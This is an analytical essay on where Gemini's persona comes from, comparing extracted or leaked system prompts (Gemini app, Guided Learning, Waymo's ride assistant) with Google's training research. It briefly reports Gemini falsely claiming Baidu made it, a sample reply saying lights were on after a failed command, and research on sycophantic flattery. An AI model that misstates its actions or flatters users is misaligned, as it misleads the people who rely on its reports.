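The app's models soon changed again. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The last was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) dates to September. At that pace, an extracted prompt can be out of date within weeks, so a quotation from one is of little use without the model and date.

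Context Awesome reproduces the archive's description from October 2026, which lists 3.8 Flash but nothing for Gemini 4. Willison recorded that Google did not make Gemini 4 Carbon generally available until 11 November, after a limited release to people working in cyber defence. The description gives only names, so it can't be used to tell whether the persona changed again. The passages to compare in the 3.8 Flash text are the role in the second sentence, the rule against feigned feelings and the default of not asking a follow-up question, since those varied most in the earlier versions.

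Google does not appear to have commented publicly on either of the May texts. The closest it has come is a general warning in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including when asked how it was trained or how it carries out its functions. That warning is a good reason to distrust Gemini's answers to questions about its instructions, but it applies less well to mkaramuk's text, because mkaramuk had asked about music.

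## Guided Learning: the tutor persona in the prompt and in training

Google has been more open about Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini app that teaches instead of just answering, than about the app's general persona. Meares (2025) confirms in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, a post on Google's blog, that system instructions make Gemini guide people towards a homework answer, and describes the persona as a patient, friendly "study buddy". Google has also published research on training its models to teach. An extracted prompt for the mode is public too, so readers can compare how the prompt and training each contribute to a persona.

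### The tutor's instructions

*Gemini Guided Learning System Prompt*, an undated page on a site that collects prompts, appears to reproduce the full prompt. The prompt casts Gemini as "a warm, friendly, and encouraging peer tutor" who says "we" and "let's". Gemini should show this role mainly through content rather than style, so it must avoid filler, generic praise, inflated language and sycophancy. It may praise effort but never the user's question. It may use emojis to mark key terms, such as a brain next to "nucleus" in a biology lesson, but shouldn't use them to express its own reactions.

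Gemini therefore has to show warmth through its teaching rather than by opening with "Great question!" If a pupil types "solve 3x + 7 = 22", it might write, "Let's take this one step at a time. We want x on its own, and there's a 7 in the way. What could we do to both sides?" For a broad topic, it should give a short overview and offer two or three numbered directions. For a simple fact, it should answer immediately and then suggest something more interesting to explore.

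According to the text, its rules take priority over "other instructions or tool calls". For example, if Gemini has run code to calculate an answer, it should still guide the user instead of just giving the result. The reference to other instructions suggests that Google adds the tutor's rules to a longer prompt, perhaps the one with the app's general persona. Stating this priority in the prompt doesn't guarantee it, because whether Gemini follows these rules over conflicting ones depends on its post-training.

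The user's requests about how to teach take precedence over the tutor's default approach. If the user is frustrated, has made two or three wrong attempts or asks for the solution, Gemini should give a hint, the next step or the answer to the current step. But the prompt also lists "Can you give me the answer?" as an example of a question about Gemini itself, which Gemini should answer by explaining its role as a learning partner. A stuck student who asks this could get either the answer or an explanation of why Gemini asks questions, and both responses would follow the prompt.

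Gemini must keep its Guided Learning instructions hidden, but if users ask about its identity, it should tell them that Guided Learning is based on LearnLM. LearnLM is Google's name for its models and training methods for teaching.

### Two versions of uncertain origin

The page doesn't record who obtained the text, when or how. The site's older address has an identical copy, which adds no independent support.

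The text is probably genuine, though its exact wording is less certain. The best evidence is in its details. Under its instructions, Gemini adds a diagram by inserting a tag with a search query of fewer than seven words, which fits Meares's account of the mode pulling pictures from a database. A sample follow-up to a question about the capital of Kansas offers the "Bleeding Kansas" period as a topic. The text also contains neither "patient" nor "study buddy", which a forger working from Google's blog post would probably have borrowed.

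Prompt Master's *Google Gemini System Prompts*, an undated page from a prompting course, quotes parts of a different version. This version has four of the same core principles in slightly different words, but calls simple factual questions "direct requests" instead of "simple recall". It also supplies stock feedback, such as "You've got it", and bans "Excellent!", "Amazing!" and "Perfect!" Prompt Master seems to shorten its sources, since its copy of the Gemini CLI prompt omits the exception that lets code exceed the three-line limit, so a rule missing from its excerpts may still have been in the original.

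The full text may be newer than Prompt Master's version. Prompt Master's sample reply about the Second World War begins "That's a huge topic", while the full text forbids the very similar "That's a fascinating topic". Google may have tightened the rule after noticing replies like the sample.

Neither version quite matches Google's description. Meares reports that the persona uses emoji to build rapport, whereas the full text limits them to the subject matter. Gemini also called one of Meares's quiz answers "perfecto!", which seems to conflict with a ban on "Perfect!", even in a Spanish lesson. Google might have changed the prompt between these accounts, or Gemini might not have followed it. Tech & Learning's *Gemini's Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* quotes a reply that begins "Let's unpack quantum mechanics", as the prompt suggests it would, but then adds an exclamation mark and a remark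 that the topic is fundamental. The tutor seems to have been a little more effusive than the prompt instructed.

### Training a model to follow teaching instructions

Google first tried to train a good tutor directly, using written and machine-generated examples of tutoring. After consulting schools and education companies, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) concluded in *LearnLM* that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult" to define, because the right behaviour depends on the pupil's age, the subject, the culture and the product. The team decided instead to train a model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer supplied.

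The training had four steps:

1. The team assembled example conversations, each starting with a different system prompt that described the teaching in that conversation.
2. It trained the model to produce the tutor's replies, given the system prompt and the conversation so far.
3. It started further conversations with other teaching prompts and asked raters how closely the model's replies followed them. It used these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies.
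4. The main model then wrote new replies, and reinforcement learning made replies with high scores more likely.

The prompts in the training examples had to be specific, because a model learns to use whatever helps it predict the next words. If a conversation starts with "Never reveal the answer; give one hint at a time", that instruction helps the model predict what the tutor does next. "Be a good tutor" helps much less, and the team found that vague instructions like this taught the model to ignore its prompt. The final step, reinforcement learning, made the model follow teaching prompts much better than the examples alone did.

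The team mixed this material into Gemini's ordinary post-training instead of adding it afterwards. Most of Gemini's other training rewards a direct answer, while a tutor often has to withhold one. These examples would conflict without system prompts, which let the model learn to hold back when the prompt calls for a tutor and to answer normally otherwise.

This training should prepare a model to follow prompts like the one extracted from Guided Learning, which has specific rules about hints, praise and reply length. Google trained the general skill and could then describe the "peer tutor" in the prompt. It could replace that tutor with a stricter one without retraining the model.

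Another page on the same site, *Gemini Coding partner System Prompt*, reproduces the instructions for a customised Gemini labelled "by LearnLM". Like the tutor, this assistant should be patient and supportive, but it should write complete code whenever possible, whereas the tutor should make the user do the work. The page doesn't identify the underlying model, so the two assistants may differ in more than their prompts.

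### How much the training added

To test LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a pupil role, a topic and a system prompt. In one, a student on a Python course wants a quick fix for faulty code. The system prompt includes an instruction to give brief, encouraging hints and a warning that a tutor who gives away too much will be fired. Experienced tutors played the pupils in conversations with LearnLM and a rival model. Other experts then compared the transcripts, making 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations.

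The experts preferred LearnLM over GPT-4o by an average of 31%, over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and over Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures measure the strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won. All of these models are now old, but the 13% is still a fairly direct measure of what the extra training added, because LearnLM was adapted from Gemini 1.5 Pro and both received the same system prompts.

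Gemini 1.5 Pro was a reasonable tutor with only a prompt, and experts gave it positive average ratings in every category of teaching quality. The people playing pupils had no substantial preference between it and LearnLM, and rated the two about equally warm. LearnLM's extra training seems to have improved its teaching more than its warmth. If Guided Learning is warmer than an ordinary chat, the cause is probably its prompt or Gemini's general post-training.

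### LearnLM becomes part of Gemini

Google added some of LearnLM's training data to Gemini 2.0. *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* (Gomes, May 2025) announced that Google was building LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5 and pointed readers to sample instructions that would bring out its teaching abilities. Google's developer page *LearnLM*, last updated in April 2026, explains that Google no longer lists LearnLM as a separate model because Gemini has included its capabilities since the 2.5 series.

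The LearnLM Team also ran a larger comparison, reported in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, not counting ties. It beat its closest rival, ChatGPT-4o, 61% of the time. Educators who played the pupils rated these two models equally good at helping them reach their goals, and one said they would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student."

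Several educators found Gemini startlingly human, and one called it "warm, encouraging and understanding". Their test took place three months before Guided Learning launched, so that mode's prompt can't have caused this impression. But the models had other teaching prompts, and the Python scenario in the earlier study told the tutor to be "encouraging and positive". The test included no version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without LearnLM's training, so we can't tell from it how much that training contributed.

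*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Classes that used it in half of their weekly maths lessons scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than other classes, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google Cloud says the gain was enough to reach the 64th percentile for pupils who used the mode for at least 12 hours. The other classes had their usual lessons, so the result combines the effects of the prompt, the training and everything else about working with Gemini.

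### The same prompt on an ordinary model

If a developer gave the Guided Learning prompt to a Gemini model without LearnLM's training, the model would probably adopt the tone and follow many of the rules. The 2024 comparison suggests it would also teach reasonably well, though not as well as a model with the training. None of the published comparisons used the Guided Learning prompt.

Google developed LearnLM because "simply improving prompting wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool", according to *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025). OpenAI, by contrast, attributed its study mode to custom system instructions, as Willison reported. That doesn't rule out relevant training at OpenAI, but it suggests that a company can build a similar tutor without a separate teaching model.

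*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes an attempt by Polygence, a company that arranges tutoring for student research projects, to build a tutor by prompting GPT-4. The prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words, and the model couldn't follow all the instructions in them. Polygence also tried Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but concluded by early 2025 that a prompted model still couldn't match a human tutor. Matching a human tutor is a higher standard than adopting a persona, and Polygence had a reason to favour training because it was training a tutoring model of its own.

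A later study, *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), gave Gemini 2.5 Flash prompts for three teaching strategies. Gemini responded to the first prompt by enthusiastically describing how it would behave. In a lesson based on examples, it gave an example and then asked the user for another. The judges had similar experiences with Gemini and ChatGPT. But Gemini 2.5 Flash already included LearnLM's training, so this was no longer a test of a model without it. Such a test would now require an older Gemini.

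A full test would compare four conditions: with and without the training, and with and without the prompt. Suppose experts scored the teaching out of ten and got these invented results:

| | No tutor prompt | Tutor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 2 | 5 |
| With the training | 3 | 8 |

The prompt alone adds 3 points and the training alone adds 1, but together they add 6. The extra 2 points come from the combination, because the training makes the model better at following the prompt. There would then be no single answer to what share of the tutor came from the prompt. Removing the prompt from the trained model would lower the score by 5 points, which could make the prompt look responsible for nearly all of the gain. The 2024 study compared only the two conditions in the right-hand column.

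### Tracing particular habits

Perczel and colleagues also held dozens of informal conversations with Guided Learning and guessed at the causes of some of its behaviors. Readers can check those guesses against the extracted prompt.

| Habit they observed | Their explanation | What the extracted prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Usually one question per reply, at the end | A prompt instruction | Stop after asking a question |
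| Multiple-choice questions, typically with three options | Training data full of bullet points | Offer two or three numbered options for broad topics and simple facts |
| Long replies, especially later in a conversation | Training, with the prompt losing influence over time | Keep most replies under 300 words |
| Little effort to learn the student's level | None given | Infer the level from the question, and ask only if it is very unclear |
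| Rephrasing the problem when a student is confused | The limits of prompting | Give the answer to the current step if the student doesn't know |

They were probably right about the single question. Their explanation for the multiple-choice questions looks doubtful, because the prompt contains an explicit instruction to give numbered options. But they also saw multiple-choice questions in the teaching modes of ChatGPT and Claude, so training may have contributed too, unless all three companies wrote similar prompts.

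The long replies are more likely to reflect a trained habit that persists despite an instruction. Even so, Guided Learning was less wordy than Gemini without it, so the prompt seems to have had some effect. The rephrasing contradicts a rule in the extracted prompt, but the prompt's date is unknown, so either Gemini ignored the rule or Google may have added it after the tests.

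## Waymo's in-car assistant: a Gemini prompt found in app code

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In December 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong reported finding instructions for an unreleased Gemini assistant in the code of Waymo's phone app. Because the text came from the app's code rather than a model's recitation, its wording is more reliable than that of almost any other Gemini persona. But Waymo wrote the persona for its own passengers, so it is limited evidence about Gemini in general.

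### The discovery and Waymo's response

The document is titled "Waymo Ride Assistant Meta-Prompt" and has more than 1,200 lines. Wong quotes long passages from it in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*. The accompanying details are the version number 1.5, a voice called Sulafat, and a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that handles speech directly. Wong had no screenshots because public versions of the app didn't yet include the feature.

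*Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (Gülen, 2025) reported on 25 December that Waymo had been testing the assistant in its taxis. That goes a little beyond what Wong found, since a prompt in the app's code doesn't show that anyone had tried the assistant in a car.

Julia Ilina, a Waymo spokesperson, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had no details to share and that its team was always "tinkering with features", some of which might never reach riders. Wong's post ends with this statement, which neither confirms nor disputes the text. Waymo could easily have denied the prompt if it thought the prompt was fake, so the reply is slight evidence that the text is real.

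### A companion who isn't the driver

The prompt introduces the model as "Gemini, a friendly and helpful AI companion" in a Waymo vehicle. Gemini is supposed to be friendly, helpful, reassuring, neutral and concise, and not to intrude on the ride. When a rider presses the button on the car's screen, Gemini must choose one of four approved greetings at random and add the rider's first name.

Under the prompt, Gemini should reply in simple language, normally in one to three sentences. If the rider is speaking, it should keep to one or two sentences and avoid lists and complicated instructions. If the rider is typing, it can give up to three sentences or detailed steps. If Gemini doesn't know which, it should assume the rider is speaking.

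The strictest rule about identity separates Gemini from the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car. Gemini must never claim to drive the car or see the road. If a rider asks, "How do you see the road?", it should explain that the Waymo Driver uses lidar (laser sensing), cameras and radar, not say "I use a combination of sensors." If a rider compliments the smooth ride, Gemini should credit the Waymo Driver. Waymo probably wants to stop riders from giving Gemini driving orders, or from losing faith in the car because Gemini answered an unrelated question wrong.

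The prompt still allows Gemini to speak for Waymo. In the sample replies, Gemini calls the Waymo Driver "our own autonomous driving technology" and the rider's safety "our highest priority". It uses "I" for itself and "our" for Waymo, but it must not use either word to suggest that it is driving.

Waymo also scripts some mild expressions of feeling. If a rider praises the music, Gemini should say it is "so glad" they are enjoying it. When Gemini can't do something that the rider could do with a button, it chooses from a list of phrases that includes "I'm not quite there yet, but I hope to be someday." The Gemini app text of 21 May 2026, by contrast, includes an instruction not to feign feelings. "Glad" may be ordinary politeness, but the line about hope presents Waymo's product plans as Gemini's own ambition and gives no evidence about whether the model hopes for anything.

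The prompt also scripts Gemini's answer to questions about its version: "I am using Gemini 2.5 Live." If Waymo switched to a newer model and forgot to edit that line, Gemini would probably state the wrong version as fact. Gemini must also choose its jokes from an approved list. In one of them, Waymo crossed the road because it had determined it was safe to do so.

### How a rule works: "Can you go faster?"

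Many of the rules have the same three parts, as The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* points out. A trigger describes a situation, an instruction tells Gemini what to do, and sample replies show the result, often with a wrong answer beside the right one. The rule for requests about driving works like this:

1. **Trigger.** The rider asks Gemini to change the car's speed, path or driving style. The example is a rider who is running late and wants to go faster.
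2. **Instruction.** Gemini must say immediately that it can't control the Waymo Driver, and reassure the rider that the Driver is designed to operate safely and obey traffic laws. It may offer related information, such as the arrival time.
3. **Wrong reply.** Gemini has no "access to the Waymo Driver's speed", but the Driver is designed to navigate safely and smoothly.
4. **Right reply.** Gemini can't control the speed because the Waymo Driver is in full control, and it can check the latest arrival time if the rider would like.

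The wrong reply is polite and sounds almost right, but "access" could mean only that Gemini can't read the speed, so the rider might ask again. The reply also offers no help to someone who is late. A model given only the instruction might treat the wrong reply as compliant, and the two samples make the difference much clearer.

Samples can also conflict with their instructions. When a comment strongly implies one action, Gemini is supposed to carry it out and then confirm. But in the sample for this rule, a rider says, "Brr, it's a little chilly", and Gemini asks what temperature they would like. We can't tell from the code whether Gemini would turn up the heat, as instructed, or ask first, as in the sample.

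Two other rules depend on how Gemini reads the rider's mood. If a nervous rider says "That seems close", Gemini should acknowledge the feeling and make a brief, confident statement about safety. If the rider is criticising the driving, Gemini must not explain, confirm or deny anything, or sound defensive or apologetic. It should give a general assurance about safety and direct complaints to the Waymo app. Either rule could apply to a remark like "That was way too close", which could express nervousness or criticism.

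Under both rules, Gemini reassures the rider without assessing what the car just did. If the rider gasped as the car passed a cyclist, Gemini would give much the same answer whether the gap was two metres or twenty centimetres. Waymo lists "providing a feeling of security" alongside safety and privacy as the assistant's highest priority, so Gemini's calm manner is company policy and isn't evidence that the car drove safely.

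### Why the text can't be a model's invention

Wong found the text in the app's code instead of asking Gemini for it, so it isn't an answer that Gemini made up. The greetings still contain a blank for the rider's first name, which a model reciting its prompt during a ride would probably have filled in.

A prompt found in app code is also easier to check. Anyone who examines the same version of the app should find the same text, so readers can rely on its exact wording, such as the use of "may" rather than "must", as they can with Gemini CLI's published source.

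Omissions are also stronger evidence when the file is complete. Wong noticed that the prompt lists tools for changing the temperature, fan speed and cabin lights, and for pausing or skipping music, but none for changing the volume, windows, seats or route. If the prompt had been extracted from the model, the model might have left out the part that listed those tools. The prompt also includes an instruction for Gemini to direct riders to other controls for these things, which supports Wong's reading.

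Readers of the blog post still have to trust Wong's copy of the file. The risk seems small because Waymo itself later announced much of the plan.

### What the file leaves out

Wong calls the document the complete system prompt, which is the natural reading, but the code alone doesn't establish that Gemini received it in exactly this form. The prompt was in a phone app, but it describes an assistant that riders start from a screen in the car. Waymo may have put a copy in the app for testing, and the car may have used a different version. The word "meta-prompt" in the title adds some doubt, because developers often use it for a prompt that generates or organises other prompts.

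Waymo's software also adds information about each rider. Wong shows a block with her full name and a history of 732 trips, 1,924 miles and 11,256 minutes. The fixed instructions allow Gemini to use no personal information except the rider's first name. Someone who had only those instructions could easily miss that Gemini also receives the rider's full name and travel history.

A server could add instructions that never appear in the app, such as new safety rules or a newer version of the whole prompt. Google or Waymo could also filter the replies.

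Finally, a real instruction may not have much effect. GPT-4 couldn't follow everything in Polygence's tutoring prompts, and Waymo's prompt is far longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer and may do better, but it is unlikely to follow every rule on every ride.

### The assistant that reached riders

Waymo launched the assistant on 29 July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls*. It runs in the Ojai, a vehicle built for Waymo's taxi service. By 20 August, Waymo had about 300 Ojais and offered public rides in them in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Waymo's whole fleet had passed 3,000 cars by the end of July, according to 钟 (2026) in *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*, so at most about a tenth of the fleet had the assistant at first.

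Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the finished product, still in beta, in enough detail for a partial comparison.

| | Prompt found in December 2025 | Assistant launched in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "AI companion", separate from the Waymo Driver | "Like a helpful passenger", independent of the Waymo Driver |
| How it starts | A button on the car's screen | The Gemini icon on the car's screen |
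| Temperature | Gemini can change it | Gemini can change it |
| Pulling over | Gemini directs the rider to a button | The rider can ask Gemini by voice |
| Other control of driving or route | None | None |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not disclosed, according to 钟 |

The role and most of the functions match, so Wong very likely found a real working document. But the rule on pulling over had changed by launch. Under the December draft, Gemini would tell a rider who said "let me out here" in moving traffic that it couldn't stop the car.

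Two other possible differences are harder to judge. Waymo states that the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, whereas the December prompt included a tool for finding the car's location. In one example, that tool returns a street name but no speed. A street name may not count as driving data, so this may not be a change. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, reports that riders can control the music, but doesn't say whether they can now control the volume.

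Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) and Waymo's post give examples of what riders can ask but none of Gemini's answers, so the launch reports don't show whether its tone matches the prompt. The phrase "like a helpful passenger" fits the friendly companion described in the prompt, but almost any company would describe its assistant that way.

A rider could easily test this by asking for a joke. If Gemini asked why the bodybuilder didn't drive himself to the gym and answered that he "wanted to Way-mo", part of the December prompt would almost certainly still be in use, unless the model had found the joke in news coverage. A different joke would prove little, since Waymo could have changed the list of jokes.

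### How much of the persona is Gemini's?

Gemini's limits in a car depend on the product rather than the underlying model. According to Google's *Chat with Gemini in your car*, drivers using Google's own assistant can ask it to call their mother, tell jokes or discuss quantum theory. Waymo's prompt also allows general questions, but it bans phone calls and limits jokes to the approved list.

Many of Waymo's rules protect Waymo. Gemini must not order food or handle payments. If a rider asks whether the car uses Tesla's Autopilot, Gemini should answer that Waymo has its own technology. If a rider mentions a video of a Waymo hitting something, Gemini must decline to discuss the incident and instead give a general assurance about safety. This last rule comes from Waymo's prompt, so the reply is not evidence that Google has trained Gemini to avoid criticism of Alphabet's companies. The Gemini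 app might discuss the same video freely.

Unlike an ordinary customer, Waymo shares a parent company with Google, whose staff may have helped write the prompt. Both companies benefit when the assistant calls itself Gemini. An unrelated business might have chosen another name and a very different character. The prompt doesn't record who wrote each line, so only some choices, such as the rules on accidents, are easy to attribute to Waymo.

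The wrong replies may reveal a little about the underlying model. In one, Gemini answers as though it were the car. In another, it says the lights are on after the command to turn them on has failed. In a third, it searches the web for how to make a car cooler instead of lowering the temperature. Waymo's developers could have made these up as warnings, but the reply about "access" to the car's speed is so close to correct that it looks like something Gemini said in testing. If so, the developers were correcting habits the model already had. But those tests may have used an earlier version of the prompt, and an instruction in that version could have caused the mistake.

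## What remains of the persona when the system prompt is absent

The wrong replies in Waymo's prompt may reflect habits that Gemini already had. Researchers can look for such habits by calling a Gemini model through the API without a system prompt and comparing its default behaviour with what an extracted prompt asks for. This comparison is easy to overinterpret, because a trait may come from training whether or not the extracted prompt mentions it. If the prompt asks for a trait that training already produces, that line may be unnecessary. A trait the prompt doesn't mention may also come from text that nobody extracted.

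### Four combinations

| | Trait appears by default | Trait doesn't appear by default |
|---|---|---|
| In the extracted prompt | Training is enough to produce the trait at least sometimes. The line may strengthen it or do nothing. | If the app shows the trait, the line is probably responsible. |
| Not in the extracted prompt | Training is probably the source, even if the extraction missed something. | If the app shows the trait, the source is something else, such as unextracted text, a filter, the user's own style or a different model. |

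Traits that the system prompt asks for are hardest to attribute when Gemini also shows them without it. Suppose Gemini with no system prompt already explains that it is an AI when someone asks about its childhood. An instruction to be honest about being an AI might make that answer more frequent or change nothing.

A trait in the prompt but missing by default is better evidence that the prompt matters. If a user typed "yo whats a good film for 2nite" and Gemini answered in slang in the app but in standard English through the API, the natural explanation would be the instruction to mirror the user's tone in mkaramuk's text of 21 May 2026, as long as both products run the same model.

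A model's behaviour without a system prompt is especially useful evidence when an extracted prompt may be incomplete. For example, Gemini joked to spijdar about a kitchen's prep notes. If the same model made such jokes with no system prompt, training would be enough to explain them, and it would hardly matter whether spijdar had the whole prompt.

Safety filters can also produce what looks like a persona. Google's developer guide gives a sample of the reply that appears when a message or an answer triggers a filter, and a user could easily take it for modesty: "I'm not able to help with that, as I'm only a language model."

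It takes many API replies to establish that a trait is absent by default. If none of 20 replies shows the trait, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, because a trait with that rate would be absent from 20 independent replies about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### What Google says it trains

Google has said publicly that it trains Gemini's persona. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Google executives Manyika and Hsiao (last updated in July 2024), lists persona among six known limitations. According to the overview, Gemini may seem to have opinions or emotions, "like love or sadness", because it learned from text in which people express theirs. Google wrote guidelines on how Gemini might represent itself and continues to fine-tune the model "to provide objective responses".

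The overview is consistent with the suspicion that the April 2024 rules on opinions and self-awareness were a model's description of its own trained habits. Within about three months of that text, Google described training against much the same behaviour.

The 21 May 2026 prompt includes a rule against feigning experiences or feelings. Google would have had little reason to include it almost two years later if the training had worked completely. Perhaps the training works most of the time and the rule covers the remaining cases, or perhaps the prompt's own instructions on empathy and humour brought the problem back.

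The best statement on tone is the public page that, like the golden rules prompt, uses the words "warm" and "vibrant". Google gives sample requests there and describes "how we're training Gemini to respond". If a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake, Gemini should explain "in a warm and genuine way" that the claim isn't factual, then give some of the popular arguments. By this description, warmth is a training target as well as a prompt instruction. But the page is for the general public, and "training" could loosely include writing a system prompt. The word "finetune" in the overview is much harder to read that way.

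Google has published neither the persona guidelines nor the training examples. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on disclosure, describes the post-training data in general terms as vetted examples of instructions and responses, human preference data and data on using tools. It scores Google 0 on disclosing how it acquired its data. Outsiders can't tell how many of the examples concern tone, or whether Google kept the 2024 aims for Gemini 3.

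### Gemini 3 is terse by default

Google's current developer guides describe a plainer assistant. According to the *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Gemini 3 models are "less verbose" by default and give direct, efficient answers. Developers who want a more conversational persona must ask for one, for example with "Explain this as a friendly, talkative assistant." Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* gives the same advice.

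The previous generation seems to have been different, at least in coding. Liang (2025), in *Why Gemini 2.5 Pro Won't Stop Talking (And How to Fix It)*, complained that the model added excessive comments and repeated code it hadn't changed. Adding "Minimize prose" to the prompt didn't help, so Liang tried a more direct instruction. The post appeared the same month Google launched Gemini CLI with its ban on chitchat, which supports the guess that Google meant the ban to restrain a trained habit.

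The terse default could also explain why Google wrote a personality into Gemini 3's prompt when the texts attributed to 2.5 Pro contain almost none. Developers who build software on Gemini mostly want short answers. If Google trained Gemini 3 to answer briefly, the consumer app would have needed something like the "thought partner" paragraph to make the model conversational again. This is only a guess about Google's motives.

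The guides don't show that Gemini 3 is cold without a system prompt. They describe length and directness, without measuring either, and a short reply can still be kind, such as "Sorry, that's a rotten day. Ring the bank first." Google could have trained Gemini 3 to be warm in few words.

Google warns that Gemini 3 will sometimes ignore other instructions to stay in an assigned persona. Training may therefore have given the model a mild manner of its own and a strong tendency to adopt whatever manner the prompt describes. If so, a prompt paragraph of about a hundred words could change the assistant a good deal, and the change would depend on both the prompt and the training.

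### Who made the model?

The name of the maker is the easiest part of a persona to check, because there is a right answer. In December 2023 people reported that Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. 21CTO's *Why Did Google’s Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu’s Model in Chinese Chats?* traces one report to a Weibo user who had tried Gemini on Poe, a service offering many companies' models. Gemini also named Baidu's founder, Li Yanhong, as its own founder. The page is a condensed repost and a weak source, but it also mentions such answers on Vertex AI. That would be useful confirmation, because Vertex AI belongs to Google, while Poe might have added text of its own.

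*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites similar reports from Hacker News and Reddit. In one, a user asked Bard whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said in Chinese that Baidu had and Google had not, and it maintained this when the user switched to English. The user's question was leading, so the Poe report is better evidence in that respect, because the user there said there had been no earlier conversation.

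Gemini's answers in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot almost certainly came from training, since Google is very unlikely to have put Baidu's name in a system prompt. Chinese web pages contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as Baidu's, and a model with little post-training on its identity in Chinese could continue the pattern.

Li and colleagues also blame inadequate fine-tuning. They put 77 questions to 27 models and found that seven were confused about their identity. They concluded that these seven were hallucinating rather than reusing another company's model, because their patterns of word use differed from those of other models. This is a reasonable argument against wholesale copying, but a model could learn to say "I am Wenxin" from a few of Baidu's conversations without picking up Baidu's style.

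Early Gemini Pro usually identified its maker correctly in English. GDELT Project's *Generative AI Experiments* describes API tests in which the model called itself "a large language model, trained by Google". It never used the name Gemini in these introductions. The API apparently didn't accept system prompts yet, so the app's prompt may have supplied the name. The model also attributed Meta's LLaMA 2 and Anthropic's Claude to Google, so its correct answer about itself is slightly weaker evidence that it could identify its maker.

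The GDELT Project also found an undocumented filter that stopped the API with an unexplained error when the text mentioned OpenAI, GPT, Baidu or Ernie (the English name for Wenxin). The filter would have cut off a model about to name OpenAI as its maker, and a tester who counted only wrong answers would have missed the mistake.

By January 2026 the evidence was more favorable to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro, the only Google model among the 41 in the *Just Ask* study, was not one of the 11 that named the wrong developer. Those 11 most often named OpenAI, DeepSeek or Anthropic. Zheng and colleagues found that six of those models never gave the right answer and three corrected themselves when challenged. The conversations printed in the study are in English, so the result doesn't rule out a remaining problem in Chinese.

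Models may do well on plain questions about their identity because developers train for them. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, often with no system prompt beyond "You are a helpful assistant." Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, directly claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. The rate fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. A prompt that names no company can't explain such large drops, so the most likely cause is better training between versions. The study tested Google's open-weight Gemma 4 but used Gemini only to ask the questions and judge the answers.

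Without a system prompt, a recent Gemini model will most likely name Google as its maker. It may be less reliable about its version, just as models are less reliable about their knowledge cutoffs. Even if Gemini 3 Pro identifies itself correctly, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 4 may not.

### Experiments that change a persona

The closest experiments on tone measure sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. None removes Google's persona paragraph from a Gemini model, but together they cover most of what such an experiment would need.

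*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has almost the right design. It used system prompts to give one model three personas and asked users to evaluate the results. One persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, another was supportive and disagreed only very gently, and the third rarely criticised at all. A baseline version had no persona prompt. Because the underlying model stayed the same, differences between the versions can be attributed to the prompts. But the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the personas were deliberately far apart. Google's paragraph, which calls for a balance of empathy and candour, would probably have a smaller effect.

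Results from one model don't transfer easily to another. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas on 13 open-weight models with up to 20 billion parameters. The models' baseline sycophancy rates ranged from 0.12 to 1.00. A model that starts at 1.00 cannot score higher, so even a very flattering persona would appear to have no effect. Agreeable personas had much more effect on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B than on Granite 3.3 2B and GPT-OSS 20B. For some models, an explicit persona seemed to reduce sycophancy compared with a generic prompt.

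A change in behaviour might also come from adding any text at all. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) controls for this by measuring how often a model agreed inappropriately with no description of the user, with the right user's description in the system prompt, and with the description of a very different person. If the wrong description has the same effect as the right one, the content can't be the reason. Likewise, if a persona's content matters, a paragraph about warmth should have more effect than an equally long paragraph about date formats.

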